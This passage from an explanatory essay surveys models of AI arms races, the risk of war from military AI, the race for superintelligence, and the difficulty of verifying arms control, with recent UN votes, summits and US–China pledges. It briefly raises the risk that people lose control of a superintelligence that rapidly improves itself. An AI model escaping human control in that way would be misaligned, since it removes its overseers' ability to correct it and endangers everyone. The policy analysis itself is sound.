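Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states, the stronger performer is only more likely to win, and a number *m* measures how decisive a lead is:

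chance that state 1 wins = *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' performance after subtracting their spending on safety, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. If state 1 leads by 0.5, it wins about 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and over 99% of the time when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning.

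Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may relax if the gap is wide, or cut corners on safety if it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. A mistaken belief about a rival can also start a race. They recall that Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into atomic bombs, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

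The state in second place may pose the greater danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models rival states that choose both when to use a technology and how safe to make it. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles on a risky version, and the danger falls if it catches up. The laggard waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is far behind. On this model, American export controls that kept China slightly behind could be more dangerous than either equality or a large gap. Making a technology safer can also backfire, because states may then use a version they would otherwise have avoided.

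In all these models the players race because it is in their interest, but self-interest can also make them slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk either outcome is possible, so the result can depend on what each company expects the other to do.

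Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. But the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risk. Companies that keep watching each other can make their own restraint depend on their rival's. Real states and companies can watch and respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide where they can see enough to do so. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

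Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used a model to estimate how much racing affects risk in the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they put into making AI more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring each company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, with no limit on speed, would cut the risk only to about 54%.

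Gan took his model's inputs of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so we can't use the model to judge whether the danger is real. If it is, the model implies that a company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a limit on everyone, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

### Whether military AI makes war more likely

Research on past arms races gives only a rough guide to their effect on war. Wallace found that rapid build-ups often came before wars. According to the review by Emery-Xu and colleagues, later studies found no such link for brief build-ups, nuclear build-ups or those between bitter rivals. Governments may also build up their weapons because they already expect a war.

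AI could make war more likely by exposing hidden nuclear forces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review the worry that AI might find missile submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defence nearly perfect, so that a state could no longer count on retaliating after an attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Simple arithmetic partly supports him. If the searches were independent, an attacker with a 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines would find all ten only about 35% of the time, and one survivor could destroy several cities. But a breakthrough in detection might expose all the submarines at once. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

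On land, drones so far seem to help the defender. Scharre told Rodriguez that soldiers in Ukraine cannot gather for an assault without drones seeing them, which is one reason the front has hardly moved. If this lasts, it should reduce the fear of sudden attack that Jervis thought so dangerous. At sea, however, drones threaten expensive fleets. Ukraine sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions. Whether AI favours attack or defence therefore depends on the place and the weapon, and it may change once both sides have large swarms.

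Military AI also makes relative strength harder to judge. A government can count a rival's tanks and decide not to fight, but it can't easily tell whose swarming software is better without a battle. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would do 10 in damage to each. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from fighting, and a division that gives both at least 40 avoids the war. If each thinks it has a 65% chance, each expects 55, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Mutual overconfidence can therefore cause a war that neither state would have fought with better information. Scharre thinks AI is especially likely to produce such overconfidence because people tend to overestimate what the technology can do.

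Kempkey and colleagues judge that small wars such as the one in Ukraine are likely to speed up competition in military AI by showing what works and spreading it. They are less sure that this raises the risk of war between great powers, because that depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack. They still think more small wars would make a great-power war more likely overall, because such wars can also draw in patrons on opposite sides and worsen relations between the great powers in general. They judge only the direction of these effects, not their size. No Cold War proxy conflict led to a direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded.

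### The race for superintelligence

Some people who speak of an AI arms race mean a competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Many of them expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow soon after. A short lead could matter more in this race than in the competition over battlefield AI, where Scharre dismisses a lead of a few months because armies take years to adopt new technology. If the first superintelligence could rapidly improve itself and design weapons that nobody else could match, a few months might be enough to decide the outcome.

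The case for racing starts from that possibility. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a comfortable American lead would also be safer, because the United States could use part of the lead to make its AI safe and then negotiate from strength.

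Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. China might attack before the United States finished, or steal the technology and erase the lead. Even if the United States won, its government might not care about safety. Their most serious objection is that people could lose control of a superintelligence, whichever country built it. Aschenbrenner's argument also works only if the leader is willing to slow down when it is closest to winning. Models differ on whether it would. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that sees a close rival drops precautions, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader pauses if the risk of disaster is high enough.

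*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the reasoning behind racing. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. That holds only if the prize outweighs the added danger. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 60, winning the race safely at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. If racing while its rival held back carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, racing would be worth 70, and the country would race. At a 50% risk, racing would be worth only 50, and the country would do better to hold back too. The disagreement is largely about how likely people are to lose control of AGI, and estimates of that vary enormously. The paper adds that the prize may be smaller than supporters think, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

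Other critics doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. Fearon and Scharre both point out that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production before it changes the balance of power. This is a strong objection to the idea of a sudden takeover with tanks and missiles, but a weaker one if the takeover relies on cyberattacks, which need no factories.

It is also unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public behaviour to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the winner would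 rule the world. However, public behaviour is limited evidence, since the Soviet Union also looked restrained about biological weapons while thousands of its scientists were making them.

A preventive attack seems unlikely for now because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and most officials probably still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. They also note that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a war to start. If American leaders race because they mistakenly believe China is racing, Chinese leaders may come to believe that they must race too, which would make the original mistake very hard to detect.

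## What agreements can limit

If each side could check whether the other was racing, an agreement might correct a mistaken belief before it did any harm. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that states seldom make such agreements, although two rivals that both stop arming could keep the same balance of power and save money. They argue that agreements are rare because inspections reveal too much to the other side.

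### The problem with inspections

A state that promises to limit its weapons has to show its rival enough to prove it is complying. But what it shows may also help the rival win a war. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal is possible only if some level of monitoring reassures one side without endangering the other.

In their model, one state might arm secretly while another watches it. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, the watched state keeps its promise if:

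[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The secret programme costs *k*, succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and brings a gain of *G* if it succeeds. On the left, *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, and τ is the probability that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded.

Suppose λ is 0.2, *G* is 60, *k* is 2 and *S* is 20. Cheating is then worth 10, and the state complies only if its rival has at least a 37.5% chance of catching it. If satellites and spies have only a 10% chance of catching it, inspectors must make up the difference. But if the inspectors also learn where to aim missiles, the rival may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

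Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that had concealed the weapons programmes to be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, while American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

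Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships because spies could count them in the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces needed inspectors, and Britain objected to inspection partly because it did not want France to discover how weak British forces were.

Careful design can make inspections safer. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can also make an agreement easier to monitor, but that a state can use the same information to gain a military advantage.

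### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies to find which make this problem worst. It rates them on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because an inspector who examines one item learns about many others.

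| | Used for a few tasks | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970. The superpowers agreed limits that satellites could check. | Warships and tanks. States relied on spying or on restricted inspections. |
| Military use looks civilian | Nuclear fuel plants. States accept intrusive inspections, which reveal little about their other forces. | Drones, cyber weapons and, since 1970, spacecraft. Attempts at control nearly always failed. |

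Long-range missiles became easier to limit by agreement without becoming less dangerous. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos that looked very different from space launch sites, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

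Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone" and expect AI to end up there. An inspector may have to examine a program's code to tell whether it is military or civilian, and doing so may also reveal how other weapons work. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, but there is no equally accepted way to establish what an AI system will do.

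This forecast extrapolates from Vaynman and Volpe's 24 cases. They left out technologies such as electricity that merely improve other weapons, so AI is not among the cases. The forecast is still a good reason to doubt that states could verify a general limit on military AI. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, although others could then detect a violation only after the damage was done.

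### Three narrower limits

A promise that only people will decide to launch nuclear weapons is narrow, because it concerns only a few command posts. But outsiders can't see whether a person or a program makes the decision, and no nuclear state is likely to let inspectors into its command system to find out. Vaynman and Volpe's scale is less useful here, because on it a technology with few uses counts as fairly safe to inspect, even if it contains a state's most valuable secrets. The promise might hold without inspections, because most leaders have little wish to give up this decision. They would be more tempted to give it up if they feared a strike that would kill them, as Soviet leaders did when they built Perimeter. Even a leader who kept the promise could launch because warning software was wrong.

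A ban on owning autonomous weapons that attack people would be very hard to verify, since a drone that waits for approval to attack may look identical to one that doesn't. It is easier to investigate how an army has used these weapons. Investigators recovered useful evidence from the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, but Russia could make the next investigation harder by encrypting the drones' computers.

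The largest computing clusters for training AI are easier to find because they occupy large sites and use a lot of electricity. States could count many of them from satellites, much as navies once counted battleships. Finding out what the clusters were computing would be much harder, since the same chips can train a medical program or a targeting program. An inspector who could tell the difference might also steal a company's designs. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could carry out the inspections and report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it.

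A cap on total computing power, like the one in Gan's model, would need less intrusive checks, because inspectors would count chips instead of reading programs. Such a cap would limit the most advanced models but do little about drones that run on a $249 computer.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

Governments have concentrated on autonomous weapons, one of the harder cases. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that on 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a non-binding resolution urging negotiations on rules in the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

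The first such resolution passed by 164 to 5 in 2023. Support has barely changed since then, but the opposition has. According to the United Nations, the opponents in 2023 were Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. Israel and North Korea abstained that year, and the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The states with most of the relevant technology have therefore moved away from the majority.

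The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on states that used this rule to obstruct progress. But the rule also encourages states that make many weapons to stay in the talks and gives them less reason to reject the result.

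In September a group of government experts agreed on a text setting out elements of an agreement, and the members then had to decide what to do with it at their review conference in Geneva. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, while the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigners wanted binding rules within a year.

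The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The mandate goes beyond another round of discussion, but any member can still block a treaty in 2028.

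Supporters of a treaty argue that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. That makes it harder to protect civilians and to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful attack. Like the signatories of the 2015 letter, they expect cheap weapons to reach armed groups, and they think armies will resist a ban once they depend on the technology.

The United States and Russia have long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. American officials have added that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) confirms that those laws apply to autonomous weapons. But they don't specify how much control a person must keep, which is the main thing a new treaty would settle. The treaty's opponents probably care at least as much about military advantage as about this legal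 argument. China says it favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", which commits it to very little.

LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although Ukraine is at war and is developing such weapons. A state under attack can therefore support common limits even while it refuses to limit its own weapons alone.

### Summits and pledges

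Governments have also tried declarations that need no inspections. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military AI at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine did, while the United States and China declined. Political will was missing too, since the declaration was not binding and included no inspections for states to fear.

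Rivals have reached more agreement on pledges about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

In December 2025, all three nevertheless voted against a resolution demanding human control, as did Russia. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution covered the whole system of nuclear command and communications, not only the decision to launch, which may be why states that accept the principle opposed it.

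Donald Trump and Xi then discussed AI at two meetings in 2026. In September, in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If a drone attacked the wrong ship, for example, its owner could use the channel to explain before the other side fired back. Trump ruled out closer cooperation, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was making Coe and Vaynman's point from the leader's side, since the state with more secrets has more to lose from inspections.

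After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced a wider understanding. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He did not define "major", so this wording might allow a drone to choose its own target during a battle, but it would not allow a machine to start the battle.

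The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control but did not quote him on military action. Bessent also insisted the understanding had nothing to do with the AI race, in which the United States "must stay ahead". Three days before the meeting, the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The understanding is a useful statement of principle, but it gives neither government a way to check on the other.

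### A treaty among willing states

States that want a ban could agree on one without the other states. Some governments did this for landmines in the 1990s, after talks under the consensus rule had produced only weak limits. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and in 1997 they finished the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines. Another group banned cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty.

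The landmine ban achieved a great deal even though several major military powers never joined. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the United States, although not a member, has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991. But the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and agreed to send antipersonnel mines in 2024. Disapproval of a weapon may therefore not last through a serious war.

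Some members have since left because they fear Russia. Lithuania left the cluster-munitions treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. Ukraine could not legally withdraw during a war, so it declared its obligations suspended, which the treaty does not provide for. About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, but those that left were among the members with the most reason to expect an invasion.

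A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have a similar membership pattern. Most of the 163 states that voted for negotiations could join without giving up much, while the states most likely to use the weapons stayed out. The treaty could still influence companies, allies and public opinion, and a member that wanted to leave would have to announce its withdrawal publicly. But states near a hostile non-member would be under pressure to leave, and a software update might let them break the ban secretly before they did.

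### Promises by a state with a large lead

A state that expected a large lead in AI could also promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival, so that frightened rivals wouldn't attack before the lead became decisive. But the promise matters most once the state is strong enough to break it, and by then its rivals may no longer be able to punish the state for doing so.

A rival needs less trust in such a promise when the leader might not gain overwhelming power. Suppose the rival expects to lose 40 by launching a preventive attack and 100 by being dominated. It will wait if it puts the chance of domination below 40%. If the leader is certain to gain overwhelming power, the rival will wait only if it puts the chance of a broken promise below 40%. If the leader has only an even chance of gaining that power, the rival will wait even if it puts the chance of a broken promise at 70%,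 because the overall chance of domination is then 35%.

In the harder case, assurances alone would probably not be enough. The leader might have to accept legal limits, let others watch how it used its AI, and share some defences with them. It would also need a technical way to prove that it had not secretly removed the limits, and no method that rivals would trust exists yet. These measures would be easier to arrange before the lead became overwhelming, while rivals still had something to bargain with.
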